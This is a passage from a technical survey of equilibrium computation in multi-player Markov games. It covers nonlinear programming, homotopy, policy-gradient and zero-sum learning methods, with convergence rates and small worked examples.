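PPAD-hardness concerns running time, so an algorithm can still find an equilibrium eventually. Even a search over finer and finer grids of policies does so, but in a turn-based game with 20 states and two actions per state, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has $101^{20}$ points, or about $10^{40}$. A convergence theorem without a rate is therefore compatible with the hardness results, but it is a weak guarantee.

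Researchers have developed much more practical methods for general games, but none has a polynomial time bound. A descent method may stop at a point that is not an equilibrium, and a gradient method may never converge unless it starts close to one. Path-following methods reach an equilibrium but may take exponentially many steps.

### A nonlinear program

In their textbook *Competitive Markov Decision Processes*, Filar and Vrieze turn the search for an equilibrium of a two-player game into a minimisation problem. The variables are the policies $\pi$ and a guess $v_i(s)$ at each player's value in each state. If the others follow $\pi$ and the guess is right about the next state, action $a_i$ is worth

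$$Q_i(s,a_i)=(1-\gamma)\,\bar r_i(s,a_i)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)\,v_i(s').$$

The problem is to minimise

$$f(v,\pi)=\sum_i\sum_s\Big[v_i(s)-\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,Q_i(s,a_i)\Big]$$

subject to $v_i(s)\ge Q_i(s,a_i)$ for every player, state and action. The constraints keep each $v_i(s)$ at or above the value of the best action, so no bracket can be negative. A bracket is zero only if player $i$ uses nothing but best actions in state $s$ and the guess is correct there. The objective is therefore zero exactly at the stationary equilibria. Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*, extend the program to any number of players.

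A small objective value $f$ also guarantees a small equilibrium gap. The constraints imply that $v_i(s)$ is at least player $i$'s best-response value. It exceeds the value of following $\pi$ by the expected discounted sum of the bracketed terms at the states visited, which is at most $f/(1-\gamma)$. So $\pi$ is a perfect $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with $\varepsilon\le f/(1-\gamma)$, and the final objective value bounds how much any player could gain by deviating from the computed policy.

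However, the objective can have local minima above zero. Suppose a ferry operator decides whether to run a boat to an island, and a café owner on the island decides whether to open. The table lists the operator's reward first.

| | Café closed | Café open |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry idle | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ferry runs | 1/2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Running the ferry is always better for the operator, and the café should then open, so the only equilibrium is for both to operate. Let the ferry run with probability $x$ and the café open with probability $y$. The operator could gain $(1-x)(1+y)/2$ by deviating and the café could gain $x(1-y)$. With one state and the lowest values that the constraints allow, $f$ is $1-\gamma$ times the sum of these gains, which is

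$$\frac{1+x+y-3xy}{2}.$$

This is zero at $x=y=1$. At $x=y=0$ it is 1/2, and any small change in $x$ or $y$ increases it. If the ferry runs occasionally, the operator's possible gain falls by $x/2$, but the closed café's possible gain rises by $x$ because it now misses customers. A steepest-descent method that starts with $x$ and $y$ both below 1/3 ends at $x=y=0$, with the ferry idle and the café closed.

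Prasad and Bhatnagar (2015), in *A Study of Gradient Descent Schemes for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tried the program on a game in which two agents collect two objects on a 4×4 grid. Even for this small game, the program has 9,632 variables and 16,676 inequality constraints. Ordinary steepest descent failed because it got stuck on the constraint boundaries. Alternating between improving the values and improving the policies, which requires only linear programs, also failed. An interior-point method, which stays strictly inside the constraints, reduced the objective from about 102 to nearly zero in 278 iterations.

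That method provably reaches a point satisfying the usual first-order conditions for a local minimum, but such a point need not be an equilibrium. Prasad and Bhatnagar give an extra condition that guarantees it is one. The condition depends on the stopping point as well as the game, so it is hard to check in advance. After the method stops, one can check whether the point is an equilibrium from the objective value instead.

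### Bellman residuals

Pérolat and colleagues replace the constraints with a second penalty. For each player, one residual measures how far $v_i$ is from the value of taking the best action for one step and then receiving $v_i$. The other measures how far $v_i$ is from the value of following $\pi$ for one step and then receiving $v_i$. If both residuals are zero everywhere, $v_i$ is the value of both player $i$'s policy and its best response to the other players' policies, so $\pi$ is an equilibrium.

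Their guarantee is conditional on making the residuals small. With squared residuals, let $L$ be the average of their sum over players and over the states in the data. Then

$$\text{average gain}\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{2C}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{L},$$

where the left-hand side is the root-mean-square gain from deviating, and $C$ measures how much more often some policy visits a state than the data do. Even with $C=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, guaranteeing an average gain of 0.01 requires $L$ to be about $5\times10^{-7}$. An average can also conceal a large gain in a few states.

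Minimising $L$ is again a non-convex problem. In the ferry game, using squared residuals removes the local minimum at $x=y=0$ but creates another, where the ferry runs with probability 1/5 and the café never opens. At that point, the operator could still gain 0.4 and the café 0.2.

Pérolat and colleagues train neural networks to reduce the residuals, relying on the success of such networks on other non-convex problems. The networks learn from recorded transitions, so the players need not interact during training. The test games are random turn-based games with 100 states, 5 actions and up to 5 players, in which each player is rewarded for keeping the game near its own target state. After training on 2,500 transitions, players could raise their rewards by at most 8 per cent on average by deviating. The results were about as good with five players as with two.

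These games had deterministic transitions, and results with random transitions were less conclusive. If the next state is random and the data contain one sample of it, the squared residual computed from that sample equals, on average, the true squared residual plus $\gamma^2$ times the variance of the next state's value. Minimising this estimate therefore biases training towards values that vary little between possible next states, even if they are wrong. A simulator that returns two independent samples of the next state would remove this bias.

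### Homotopy methods

A homotopy method starts with an easy game, gradually changes it into the game to be solved, and tracks an equilibrium as the game changes. *Stationary equilibria in stochastic games* (Herings and Peeters, 2004) does this by extending Harsanyi's linear tracing procedure from one-shot games to Markov games.

The procedure needs a guess at each player's policy. At stage $t$, each player best-responds as if the others followed the guess with weight $1-t$ and their actual policies with weight $t$. At $t=0$ each player only has to solve a separate decision process, and at $t=1$ they play the original game.

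In the fishery, suppose boat 1 guesses that boat 2 fishes hard with probability 0.9, and boat 2 guesses that boat 1 does so with probability 0.2. At $t=0$, boat 1 fishes hard and boat 2 fishes gently. As $t$ increases, boat 2 gives more weight to what boat 1 actually does, and expects hard fishing with probability $0.2(1-t)+t$. This probability reaches 1/2 at $t=0.375$, where boat 2 is indifferent between fishing hard and fishing gently. The path then stays at $t=0.375$ while boat 2 goes from always fishing gently to always fishing hard, and continues to $t=1$ with both boats fishing hard. If both had guessed 0.2, the path would have led to the equilibrium in which both fish gently.

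If boat 1's guess is 0.8 instead of 0.9, both boats become indifferent at exactly $t=0.375$, and the path splits into two branches, one leading to hard fishing and the other to gentle fishing. Such coincidences are rare, and the convergence theorem of Herings and Peeters covers almost all games. They also prove that almost all games have an odd number of stationary equilibria. The fishery has three, and the token game has one.

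*The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure* (Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to every finite discounted game. It adds a logarithmic penalty that keeps every action's probability above zero until the end. The path then has no corners like the one at $t=0.375$, which makes it much faster to follow. *An Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Stationary Equilibria* (2022) also uses a logarithmic barrier and can start from any stationary policies.

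The software package sGameSolver implements the logarithmic tracing procedure and a second homotopy, in which players make mistakes but choose better actions more often, and the mistakes gradually disappear.

These are the strongest convergence guarantees for unrestricted games, but they do not bound the length of the path. The path can also turn back, so that $t$ decreases for a while before increasing again. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani showed in 2011 that finding the equilibrium selected by the linear tracing procedure is PSPACE-complete, even for one-shot games. This makes it at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and probably much harder than finding an arbitrary equilibrium.

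Each step can also be slow. Prasad and colleagues estimate that a step of the 2004 procedure takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of joint actions. Five players with five actions each have 3,125 joint actions in every state.

### Gradient domination

In policy gradient methods, each player repeatedly changes its policy in the direction that increases its own value fastest, and projects the result back onto the set of policies:

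$$\pi_i\leftarrow\mathrm{Proj}\big(\pi_i+\eta\,\nabla_{\pi_i}V_i^{\pi}(\mu)\big).$$

If play visits every state, the players cannot get stuck at poor local maxima, even though a player's value is not a concave function of its policy.

Let $d^{\pi}(s)$ be the discounted share of time that play spends in state $s$, and let $A_i(s,a_i)$ be the advantage of an action, meaning the gain to player $i$ from taking $a_i$ once in state $s$ and then returning to its current policy. If player $i$ switches permanently to $\pi_i'$, we can add up the advantages of its new actions along the new path of play. This gives the exact gain

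$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\sum_{a_i}\pi_i'(a_i\mid s)\,A_i(s,a_i),$$

where $\pi'=\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}$. The gradient predicts a gain of

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\sum_{a_i}\pi_i'(a_i\mid s)\,A_i(s,a_i).$$

The two expressions differ only in how they weight the states. Take $\pi_i'$ to be a best response, and let $D$ be the largest ratio $d^{\pi'}(s)/d^{\pi}(s)$. In each state, the best response's average advantage is at most the largest advantage of any action, which is never negative. Replacing $d^{\pi'}$ with $D\,d^{\pi}$ therefore gives an upper bound:

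$$\text{largest possible gain}\;\le\;D\times\text{largest gain that the gradient predicts}.$$

This inequality is called gradient domination. If no player has a first-order improvement, the right-hand side is zero for every player, so $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium. When $\mu$ gives every state positive weight, $D$ is at most $1/((1-\gamma)\min_s\mu(s))$.

In the fishery, suppose the stock starts healthy, boat 1 fishes hard and boat 2 fishes gently. Boat 1 can gain 1/6 by switching to gentle fishing, but the gradient predicts a gain of only 1/18. With time discounted, the stock is healthy 1/3 of the time under the current policies and all of the time after the switch, so $D=3$ and the bound holds with equality.

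The result fails if play never reaches some states. Suppose a player starts in state A and can stay there for a reward of 0 or move to state B, where one button gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0. If the player always stays in A and would press the button that gives 0 in B, changing either choice alone does not increase the reward. The gradient is therefore zero, even though changing both choices would increase the reward.

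### Cycling and local convergence

Gradient domination identifies the points where gradient play can stop, but it does not guarantee that gradient play reaches one, because each player follows the gradient of its own value function and every update changes the other players' value functions. In potential games, a single function tracks all the players' improvements, which makes global convergence possible.

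The token game shows how players' policies can cycle as they learn. In its only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends the token with probability $p=2/3$ and player 2 with probability $q=5/12$. If $p$ is slightly above $2/3$, player 2 gains by sending more often. That makes sending less attractive to player 1, so $p$ falls, then $q$ falls, and the cycle continues.

Close to the equilibrium, the gradients for $p$ and $q$ are approximately $-b\,\Delta q$ and $c\,\Delta p$, where $\Delta p$ and $\Delta q$ are the distances from equilibrium and $b$ and $c$ are positive constants. Neither gradient depends on the player's own probability to first order, because each player is indifferent when the other is at its equilibrium probability. With a fixed step size $\eta$, every step multiplies the distance from equilibrium, measured in suitable units, by about

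$$\sqrt{1+\eta^2bc}>1.$$

Play therefore spirals outwards. If $\mu$ gives both states positive weight, play can stop only at the equilibrium, so it never converges unless it lands there exactly.

Other equilibria do attract nearby play. The main condition in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria in General Stochastic Games* (Giannou et al., 2022) is second-order stationarity, which requires roughly that a small move away from the equilibrium in any direction creates gradients that push play back. If play starts close enough to such an equilibrium and the step sizes are suitable, play converges to it with high probability. When players estimate their gradients from sampled play with the standard REINFORCE method, the squared distance to the equilibrium after $n$ steps is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

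Convergence to a strict equilibrium, where every player would lose by deviating, takes finitely many steps. Such an equilibrium is deterministic, so it lies at a corner of the set of policies. The gradient does not shrink to zero near the corner, and the projection keeps the policies there once they reach it.

Both results are local, and in the fishery the starting point determines which equilibrium the boats reach. If boat 1 fishes hard with probability $x$ and boat 2 with probability $y$, boat 1's gradient from a healthy stock is

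$$\frac{2y-1}{2(1+2x+2y)^2},$$

and boat 2's is the same with $x$ and $y$ exchanged. Adding the two shows that $x+y$ falls when it is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. With small steps, the boats therefore end up both fishing gently or both fishing hard, for values of 1/2 or 1/5 each.

Neither the equilibrium in which both boats toss coins nor the token game's equilibrium satisfies the second-order condition. A player that randomises between equally good actions can shift probability between them without changing its own value, so the gradient of that value does not move it back to the equilibrium.

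### Uncoupled dynamics

Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result for uncoupled dynamics limits how much a better learning rule can help, because it covers a large family of rules. They consider one-shot games in which each player continuously adjusts its action probabilities according to a smooth, deterministic function of all the players' current probabilities and its own payoffs. No such dynamics converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium.

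The reason generalises what happens in the token game. Suppose each player has two actions, and let $x_i$ be the probability that player $i$ chooses the first. The rule is $\dot x_i=F_i(x;u_i)$, where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff table. Suppose every player randomises in the only equilibrium, $x^*$. Play must not change at $x^*$, so $F_i(x^*;u_i)=0$.

We can change the other players' payoffs slightly so that the equilibrium value of $x_i$ moves and all the other probabilities stay the same, because player $i$'s equilibrium probability depends on what makes the others indifferent, not on $u_i$. This change leaves $F_i$ the same, but $F_i$ must also be zero at the new equilibrium. It is therefore zero over a range of $x_i$, so $\partial F_i/\partial x_i=0$ at $x^*$.

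Small disturbances die out exponentially only if all eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives $\partial F_i/\partial x_j$ have negative real parts. This is impossible here because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which are all zero. In the three-player game that Hart and Mas-Colell use, play moves away from the equilibrium.

The result also applies to general Markov games, which include one-shot games. It does not cover rules that use the other players' rewards or rules that combine memory with randomness, and it does not rule out convergence in restricted classes of games. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that players with limited memory can reach an approximate equilibrium in every one-shot game without knowing each other's payoffs. Their procedures essentially search at random until no player wants to change, so they do not avoid the hardness results.

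### Two claims of general convergence

Akchurina (2009) presented an algorithm for general-sum games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, with convergence to Nash equilibrium as part of the title. It numerically follows a version of the replicator dynamics from evolutionary game theory, in which

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\pi_i(a_i\mid s)=\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,A_i(s,a_i).$$

The algorithm makes actions that do better than the current policy more likely. It converged in a high percentage of randomly generated games, but Prasad and Bhatnagar point out that there is no formal proof of convergence. No general proof is possible for the policies themselves, because in games with one state the replicator dynamics are smooth, deterministic and uncoupled, and the impossibility result applies to them.

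Prasad and colleagues claim to prove that their algorithm ON-SGSP converges to the set of stationary equilibria with probability 1, but they give no rate. ON-SGSP is an actor-critic method in which the critic estimates the values of the current policies with fast updates, and the actor changes the policies more slowly. The theorem assumes that all players use the algorithm and that play keeps returning to every state whatever the policies are. The impossibility result does not apply to ON-SGSP because players observe one another's rewards.

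The actor tries to reduce Filar and Vrieze's objective. It changes the probability of $a_i$ in state $s$ by an amount proportional to

$$\sqrt{\pi_i(a_i\mid s)}\;|A_i(s,a_i)|,$$

and it raises the probability if taking $a_i$ would increase the players' total value, and lowers it otherwise. This follows from the form of the objective, since for fixed $v$ the only way to reduce $f$ is to increase the total of the players' expected action values. Once the critic's estimates are correct, however, $f$ is zero for every policy, and only the constraints distinguish equilibria from other policies.

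The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample to the theorem. When both players cooperate, a player who switches to defection gains 0.4 and the other loses 0.6. Their total payoff falls, so the algorithm makes defection less likely. Cooperation gives a higher total whatever the other player does, so the players move towards mutual cooperation from any policies that give both actions positive probability. But the only stationary equilibrium of this game is mutual defection. The mistake is in a lemma meant to show that non-equilibrium points like this one are unstable. The lemma assumes that an action's probability rises whenever the action benefits the player who takes it, but the direction of the update depends on the total payoff.

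The experiments do not make up for this. One uses a one-state game with three actions per player and two equilibria. ON-SGSP reached an equilibrium in all 100 runs, whereas Nash-Q failed in 95 and friend-Q in 40.

The other experiment is much larger, with 810,000 states. Two agents move on a 30×30 grid and try to stay close together. ON-SGSP brought them into a 4×4 area after about 20 million iterations, while Nash-Q and friend-Q only got them into an 8×8 area. ON-SGSP completed 50 million iterations in 42 minutes, compared with nearly 50 hours for Nash-Q.

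The agents in this game always receive the same reward, so an action that raises their total reward also benefits the agent who takes it, and the conflict that makes the theorem fail cannot arise. The step sizes also made the policies change faster than the value estimates in the long run, which is the opposite of what the theorem assumes. For the large grid, Prasad and colleagues report the distance between the agents, which does not show how much either agent could gain by deviating.

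## Two-player zero-sum games

A form of value iteration has a polynomial time bound for two-player zero-sum games, unlike the methods for unrestricted games. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, used it to prove that these games have stationary equilibria, a proof that Deng and colleagues describe as the first of its kind.

Let $r(s,a,b)$ be player 1's reward in state $s$ when player 1 chooses $a$ and player 2 chooses $b$. Player 1 tries to maximize its own value, which player 2 tries to minimize.

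### Shapley's theorem

Given an estimate $v(s)$ of player 1's value in each state, the stage game at $s$ has the payoff matrix

$$M_s(v)_{ab}=(1-\gamma)\,r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,v(s').$$

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every zero-sum matrix game $M$ has a single value, $\mathrm{val}(M)$. Player 1 can randomise so as to get at least $\mathrm{val}(M)$ on average whatever player 2 does, and player 2 can randomise so as to hold player 1 to at most $\mathrm{val}(M)$. Linear programming finds the value and both mixed actions in polynomial time. Shapley's operator $T$ replaces each estimate with the value of its stage game:

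$$(Tv)(s)=\mathrm{val}\big(M_s(v)\big).$$

This operator is a contraction. Suppose no entry of $M$ differs from the same entry of $M'$ by more than $d$. If player 1 uses its optimal mixed action for $M'$ in the game $M$, it gets at least $\mathrm{val}(M')-d$, so $\mathrm{val}(M)\ge\mathrm{val}(M')-d$. The same argument with the matrices exchanged gives $|\mathrm{val}(M)-\mathrm{val}(M')|\le d$. The entries of $M_s(v)$ and $M_s(w)$ differ by at most $\gamma$ times the largest difference between $v$ and $w$, so

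$$\|Tv-Tw\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|v-w\|_\infty.$$

Repeatedly applying $T$ therefore converges to a single fixed point $v^*$ from any starting estimate. In general-sum games the proof fails at the first step, because a stage game can have several equilibria with different payoffs.

### From values to policies

An estimate $v$ gives policies in which each player uses its optimal mixed action for $M_s(v)$ in every state $s$. Suppose that applying $T$ to $v$ changes no state's estimate by more than $\delta$. Then, whatever player 2 does, player 1's weighted reward now plus the discounted estimate at the next state is on average at least $v(s)-\delta$. Adding up the shortfalls over all steps, with weights $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\dots$, shows that player 1 gets at least $v(s)-\delta/(1-\gamma)$. By the same argument, player 2 holds player 1 to at most $v(s)+\delta/(1-\gamma)$. So neither player can gain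 more than $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ by deviating, from any starting state. At the fixed point $v^*$, $\delta$ is zero, so the policies are an exact perfect equilibrium and $v^*$ is the value of the game.

Start with $v=1/2$ in every state. All entries of the first stage games lie between $\gamma/2$ and $1-\gamma/2$, so the first application of $T$ changes the estimates by at most $(1-\gamma)/2$. After $k$ applications, one more would change them by at most $\gamma^k(1-\gamma)/2$, and the policies are a perfect $\gamma^k$-equilibrium. Since $\gamma^k\le e^{-(1-\gamma)k}$, an error of $\varepsilon$ requires at most

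$$k=\Big\lceil\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}\Big\rceil$$

iterations. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$ that is 691. With 1,000 states, the method solves 691,000 small linear programs. Its running time grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, which is better than the open problem asks for.

For example, suppose a burglar breaks into either a bank or a shop every night, and a guard can watch only one of them. An unwatched bank gives the burglar a reward of 1 and an unwatched shop 1/2. If the guard is watching the building, the burglar goes to prison and gets nothing from then on. With $\gamma=0.8$, the stage game while the burglar is free is

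| | Guard watches bank | Guard watches shop |
|---|---|---|
| Burglar chooses bank | 0 | $0.2+0.8v$ |
| Burglar chooses shop | $0.1+0.8v$ | 0 |

If we set the value in prison to 0 and start with $v=0.5$, the successive estimates are 0.273, 0.181, 0.143, 0.127 and 0.121, and they converge to about 0.116. In the final stage game, the burglar chooses the bank with probability 0.40 and the guard watches it with probability 0.60. If there were only one night, these probabilities would be 1/3 and 2/3. Future earnings add the same amount to the value of a successful burglary at either building, which reduces the relative difference between the two.

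A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but they all have the same values. Any optimal policy for player 1 forms an equilibrium with any optimal policy for player 2, so the players don't have to agree on which equilibrium to play.

### Learning at two speeds

A program with access to a simulator can estimate all the rewards and transition probabilities and then apply Shapley's method to the estimates. It is harder to guarantee that two players will reach an equilibrium if each updates only its own policy.

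Simple gradient steps can spiral outwards, as they do in the token game, even when the game has only one state. In matching pennies, player 1 gets 1 if two coins show the same side and 0 otherwise. Let player 1 show heads with probability $1/2+u$ and player 2 with probability $1/2+w$, so that player 1's expected reward is $1/2+2uw$. If both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, $u$ changes by $2\eta w$ and $w$ by $-2\eta u$. Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium $u=w=0$ by $\sqrt{1+4\eta^2}$, an increase of about 2 per cent for $\eta=0.1$.

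In a matrix game, the players can cancel out the cycling by averaging their policies over time. The proof requires each player's payoff to be linear in its own policy, which is generally not true in a Markov game, so averaging may not work there. A change of policy in one state also alters the stage games in the states that lead to it.

One remedy is to store a value estimate for each state and update it much more slowly than the policies. While the estimates barely move, each state is almost a fixed zero-sum matrix game, and there are many learning rules that solve those. Once the policies nearly solve the stage game at $s$, the payoff that the players observe there is close to $(Tv)(s)$. Moving $v$ a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards $Tv$ multiplies the largest error by at most

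$$(1-\beta)+\beta\gamma=1-\beta(1-\gamma),$$

so the slow updates carry out Shapley's iteration in small steps.

### Optimistic gradient steps

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent...*, combine slow value estimates with a gradient method that does not spiral outwards. In each state, a player stores the policy it is playing and a second policy, which we will call its anchor. Round $t$ has five steps in every state $s$:

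1. Form the stage game $M_s(v)$ from the current value estimates.
2. For each player, compute the expected payoff of every action against the policy that the other player is using. These payoffs are the player's gradient.
3. Move player 1's anchor by $\eta$ times its gradient and player 2's anchor by $-\eta$ times its gradient, and project both back onto the set of probability distributions.
4. From each new anchor, take another step of the same size with the same gradient, and project again. The results are the policies for round $t+1$.
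5. Replace $v(s)$ with $(1-\alpha_t)v(s)+\alpha_t\rho$, where $\rho$ is the expected payoff in the stage game under the policies of round $t$.

Step 4 is called optimistic because it uses the latest gradient as a prediction of the next one. In matching pennies, $u$ now changes by $2\eta(2w_t-w_{t-1})$, which corrects for the direction player 2 is moving. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance from equilibrium eventually shrinks by about 2.1 per cent per step, whereas ordinary gradient steps increase it by 2 per cent.

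The learning rate for the values is $\alpha_t=(H+1)/(H+t)$ with $H=2/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.99$ it falls from 1 in the first round to 0.17 in round 1,000 and 0.002 in round 100,000, while $\eta$ stays constant.

The proof tracks the squared distance between the anchors and the nearest equilibrium. In a fixed matrix game, each round adds a penalty that depends on how far the policies moved in the previous round and subtracts a bonus that depends on how far they move in the current one. Over many rounds, the bonuses outweigh the penalties. A Markov game adds further penalties for changes in the stage game and for its distance from the true one. Wei and colleagues bound these using the slow learning rate and the factor $\gamma$ in Shapley's operator.

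With exact gradients, they prove that after $T$ rounds the squared distance from the anchors to the set of equilibria, averaged over states, is at most of order

$$\frac{|S|^2}{\eta^4C^4(1-\gamma)^4\,T}.$$

This is a last-iterate guarantee, and it is the same for both players. The constant $C$ measures how quickly the incentive to deviate grows as the policies move away from equilibrium. It is positive in every game but can be arbitrarily small, even with one state and two actions per player. For example, if the reward in matching pennies is 0.001 instead of 1, $C$ is at most about 0.001.

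The theorem also requires $\eta$ to be at most $10^{-4}\sqrt{(1-\gamma)^5/|S|}$. With 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$ this is about $3\times10^{-8}$, so $1/\eta^4$ alone is at least $10^{30}$. The bound is far too large to predict how long the method takes in practice. Wei and colleagues also prove a random-iterate guarantee: the average gap over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$. The factor in front is polynomial in the size of the game and $1/(1-\gamma)$ and does not depend on $C$.

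If the players don't know the game, they can estimate their gradients by keeping their policies fixed, with a little random exploration added, for many steps between updates. Each player needs to see only the state, its own action and its own reward, but both must update on the same schedule. Every state must also come up often enough, so Wei and colleagues assume that the expected time to get from any state to any other is bounded, whatever stationary policies the players use. Reducing the average gap to $\xi$ then takes on the order of $1/\xi^8$ steps of play, up to logarithmic factors.

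A player can also use the method against an opponent who does not use it. A stationary opponent is in effect part of the environment, so the player faces a game where the opponent has only one action. The convergence theorem applies to that game too, so the player converges to a best response.

### Policy gradients with unequal step sizes

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) gives a method that stores no value estimates. Both players follow the gradient of the game's overall value, but one takes much smaller steps. The fast player then stays close to a best response, and the slow player in effect improves its worst-case value. Anne Condon found a similar contrast for turn-based games in 1990. The players may cycle forever if both repeatedly switch to best responses, but they converge if one improves its policy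 step by step while the other best-responds.

Players learn from separate episodes. Each episode starts from μ and has at least a fixed probability of ending at every step. Players see the states and their own actions and rewards, and estimate their gradients with REINFORCE. For a target error of $\varepsilon$, the slow player's step size is proportional to $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast player's to $\varepsilon^6$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the constants of proportionality are equal, the slow player's step size is about 30,000 times smaller.

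The number of episodes is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, the size of the game, the inverse of the stopping probability and a mismatch coefficient. This coefficient is like the ratio $D$ in gradient domination. It is large if μ gives low probability to a state that a best response would visit often.

The guarantee covers only the slow player, whose policies are on average within $\varepsilon$ of optimal against the worst possible opponent. Running the method again with the roles swapped gives a good policy for the other player. The players must agree beforehand which of them will be slow, so they are not fully independent.

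Daskalakis and colleagues wanted a method with equal step sizes whose last iterate converges. They tested the extragradient method, which takes a trial step and then updates the original policy using the gradient at the trial point. It converged in their experiments, but they could not prove that it always does, even for single-state games where the players' actions affect when play stops. The usual proof requires the gradients always to point at least slightly towards some fixed solution, and Daskalakis and colleagues give a game with two actions per player where this condition fails. The method of Wei and colleagues avoids this problem by using gradients of the stage games instead of the overall value.

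### Fictitious play and Q-learning

In fictitious play, a player estimates the opponent's mixed action from past play and best-responds to the estimate. *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games* (Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar, 2020) extends this to Markov games by having each player also estimate the value of every joint action. At each step, a player best-responds in the current stage game, observes the opponent's action and updates both estimates for that state. After $c$ visits to a state, the step sizes could be $c^{-0.6}$ for the opponent's mixed action and $1/c$ for the action values. By the 1,000th visit, the step size for the action values is about 16 times smaller.

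The players must observe each other's actions, but they don't need to observe each other's rewards or know that the game is zero-sum. Each player has its own value estimates, so the stage games they think they are playing may not be zero-sum. This complicates the proof, because fictitious play does not always converge in general-sum games. Sayin and colleagues show that the two players' estimates add up to zero in the limit.

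If the players know their own rewards and the transition probabilities, and play visits every state infinitely often, their estimates converge to a stationary equilibrium with probability 1. If they must learn the rewards and transitions from experience, they explore at random with a small probability, and the remaining error is proportional to that probability. In both cases, the estimates of the mixed actions converge, but the players choose a single action at every step and may keep switching.

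In *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) remove the need to see the opponent's actions. A player observes only the state, its own action and its own reward, and may not know that it has an opponent. For each state $s$, it stores a value $v(s)$ and a value $q(s,a_i)$ for each of its own actions $a_i$. It chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{q(s,a_i)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. If the player has two actions with values of 0.6 and 0.5, and $\tau=0.1$, it chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time.

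After each step, the player moves $q(s,a_i)$ towards the reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state, and moves $v(s)$ more slowly towards the average of $q$ under its current policy. It divides the step size for $q$ by the probability of the action it took, so rarely chosen actions get larger updates and all the action values change at the same average rate. Without this correction, the estimates for rarely chosen actions would lag behind changes in the opponent's policy.

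If every state can be reached from every other whatever actions the players take, and $\tau$ falls to zero slowly enough, the value estimates converge to the equilibrium values and a weighted average of each player's past policies converges to an equilibrium. If each state is only guaranteed to be reachable from every other by some sequence of actions, $\tau$ must stay above zero, and the value estimates end up with an error at most proportional to the final $\tau$.

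Neither this Q-learning method nor fictitious play has a proven rate of convergence. But unlike the method of Wei and colleagues, neither method requires players to keep their policies fixed while collecting data.

### The best last-iterate rate

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives the best rate so far for players who learn during one continuous run of play. Under bandit feedback, a player sees the reward for the action it took but not the rewards other actions would have given. The players see the states and their own actions and rewards. They must also know that the game is zero-sum, so that both can work out player 1's reward and compute identical value estimates.

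The algorithm keeps a fast and a slow value estimate for each state. The fast estimate averages the payoffs that the players observe. The slow estimates define the stage games. They move towards the fast estimates by a limited amount, and only after play has visited every state at least once since their last move, so even in rarely visited states the policies get at least one update before the stage game changes. A logarithmic penalty keeps the policies' probabilities away from zero. The penalty shrinks over time, but more slowly while the fast and slow estimates are far apart.

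Suppose the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most $L$, whatever stationary policies the players use. With high probability, the sum of the two players' possible gains after $t$ steps is then at most of order

$$\frac{(|A_1|+|A_2|)\,(L+1)^{1/4}}{(1-\gamma)^{5/4}\,(t+1)^{1/4}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds at all steps simultaneously and from every starting state, and the players do not need to know $L$.

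Three earlier algorithms have last-iterate rates under similar assumptions. Wei and colleagues developed the first. In 2023, Yang Cai and colleagues obtained a slower rate than Wei's, but theirs was the first to cover every step of a continuous run. In 2024, Zaiwei Chen and colleagues matched Wei's rate for the expected gap.

| Algorithm | Gap after $t$ steps | Guarantee covers | Factor by which $t$ must grow to halve the bound |
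|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 2021 | $t^{-1/8}$ | Final policies | 256 |
| Yang Cai and colleagues, 2023 | $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ for any $\nu>0$ | Every step | More than 512 |
| Zaiwei Chen and colleagues, 2024 | $t^{-1/8}$ | Final policies, on average | 256 |
| Zhang, 2026 | $t^{-1/4}$ | Every step | 16 |

The exponent 1/4 is probably the best possible with this feedback. Fiegel and colleagues proved in 2025 that, even in one-state games, the root-mean-square gap of such learners cannot shrink faster than $t^{-1/4}$ in general. Players who also see each other's actions can learn faster.

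The assumption about $L$ excludes the fishery and the burglar game, because play can never leave the collapsed state or the prison. Even when $L$ is finite, it may be exponential in the number of states. In a corridor where every step sends the players back to the beginning with probability 1/2, advancing 20 steps takes about 2 million steps on average. Zhang's algorithm needs a number of steps proportional to $L+1$ to reach a given gap, so it is efficient only when $L$ is not too large.

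### Exact solutions and discount factors close to 1

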